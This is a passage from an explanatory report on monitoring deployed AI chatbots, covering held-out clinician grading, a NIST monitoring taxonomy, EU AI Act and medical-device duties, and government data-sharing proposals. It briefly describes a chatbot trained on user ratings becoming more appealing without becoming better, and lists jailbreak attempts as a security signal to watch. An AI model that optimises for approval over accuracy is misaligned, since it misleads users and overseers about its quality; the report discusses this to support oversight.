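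A held-out measure, one that the developer doesn't use in training, can reveal this, as Meta's separate helpfulness scores did. For example, the operator of a medical chatbot might train it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and have clinicians grade a random sample of its answers for monitoring only. If the ratings rise while the clinicians' grades stay flat, the operator should suspect that the chatbot has only become more appealing.

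Held-out measures also become less reliable over time because operators use them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 equally good versions each receive 400 ratings, giving each version's score a standard error of 1.5 points. On average, the top-scoring version will look about 2.8 points better than it is. The operator can correct this by measuring that version again on new conversations. Correcting for years of releases that all had to pass the same test is much harder, and the operator may eventually need to replace the test.

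### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues' NIST report on monitoring, published in March 2026, draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table illustrate these categories for a chatbot.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to a fixed set of questions |
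| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Error rates on each type of server |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Ratings, complaints and signs of over-reliance |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to talk the model out of its rules |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Whether the operator deletes logs on time |
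| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on patients' health or users' social lives |

Thumbs ratings and sentiment fall mostly under human factors, while Anthropic's faults began as operational problems. The categories are useful partly because one team may watch the servers and another the complaints. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published excerpts. This suggests researchers may be neglecting something practitioners worry about, though the difference could also reflect who attended the workshop.

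Practitioners said they often had no reliable set of correct answers to compare replies with, and found it hard to combine logs from different parts of a system. Some described waiting months for approval of even low-risk studies of users. Monitoring also costs money, which customers may not want to pay. Participants asked how often to check a system, and one wondered whether "continuous" really meant continuous. The right frequency presumably depends on how quickly a failure could hurt someone. A daily check might suit guideline errors, but a message about suicide needs a response within minutes.

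One participant warned that people would ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the tendency to study whatever has plentiful data. For example, an operator with millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no health records will tend to spend most of its time studying the ratings.

Rao and colleagues collected these views but did not test which monitoring methods work. A frequently mentioned obstacle isn't necessarily the most harmful one, and the report contains no procedure that an operator could adopt as is.

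### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, according to a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. Other articles require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of satisfaction, so an operator might comply by charting only totals, which could not reveal a fault in 5% of its traffic.

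These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services.
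- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Medical devices are among the products that the Act lists.

The Commission also has to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Systems on the market before the new dates have a grace period, which they lose if their design changes significantly. That grace period might be short for a chatbot whose operator replaces the model every few months.

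Medical products have separate rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to monitor safety systematically after release (post-market surveillance), including by considering users' feedback and complaints. In the United States, manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA encouraged plans for monitoring the performance of AI-enabled devices after release.

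Many chatbots that people use for health fall outside these rules. A product is generally a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that gives general information and is instructed not to diagnose may not qualify, although the boundary can be unclear. ChatGPT and Claude don't become high-risk under the AI Act just because many people ask them about symptoms. The models behind them have separate obligations, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires monitoring after release. But signing the code is voluntary, and its monitoring provisions concern severe, large-scale risks. A specialised medical product with a thousand users may therefore face stricter rules on monitoring for ordinary wrong answers about drugs than a general chatbot with a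 billion users.

It is also uncertain how well such duties work in practice. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely checked whether specific legal obligations take effect when a deployed system causes harm.

### Should governments connect the data?

Even a conscientious operator has only part of the information. The company that trains a model may not know which businesses use it, and a business that builds a chatbot on the model may not know what happened to its customers. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should help connect three kinds of information: where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

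Usage figures make incident reports easier to interpret. Suppose one chatbot has 40 reports of dangerous dosage advice from one million medication questions, and another has 80 from ten million. The second has twice as many reports, but its reported rate is only a fifth as high. Without usage figures, regulators may end up investigating whichever product is most popular.

Better incident reporting would also help. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system for AI like those that collect reports of adverse events in healthcare and transport. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that public databases can reveal incidents that providers' own monitoring misses. However, those databases draw heavily on media reports, and participants at the NIST workshops complained that current incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Failures that are hard to notice, such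 as a patient never asking about a useful drug, will rarely make the news.

Stein and colleagues suggest starting with fairly coarse figures, such as the number of users, use by sector and region, and service downtime. As a precedent, the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Such figures could show that many hospitals depend on one model, but not whether its advice helped patients. That would require records linking individual outputs to outcomes, as MedLog proposes, which are far more sensitive.

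Privacy is therefore a serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families, let alone a government. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, acknowledge that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They mention the option of restricting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. Collecting only totals, or chat histories that users volunteer, is less intrusive, though donors select themselves much as raters do.

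Monitoring funded by the industry can be of low quality, but independent researchers need money and access to data. Attackers could also learn what works from reports of misuse, so Stein and colleagues want some reports to be shared only among trusted organisations.

Companies object that usage figures would reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication might encourage useful competition. They also warn that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. Voluntary sharing avoids some of the legal difficulty but brings back selection bias, because companies with the most to hide may not cooperate as much as others.

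According to Stein and colleagues, accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries, and incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. For AI, they recommend that governments start cheaply, by tracking public reports of harm, and consider mandatory reporting of major incidents later. Even then, there would be a gap in monitoring models whose weights anyone can download, because a clinic that runs one on its own computers may be the only organisation with a log of the model's replies to patients.
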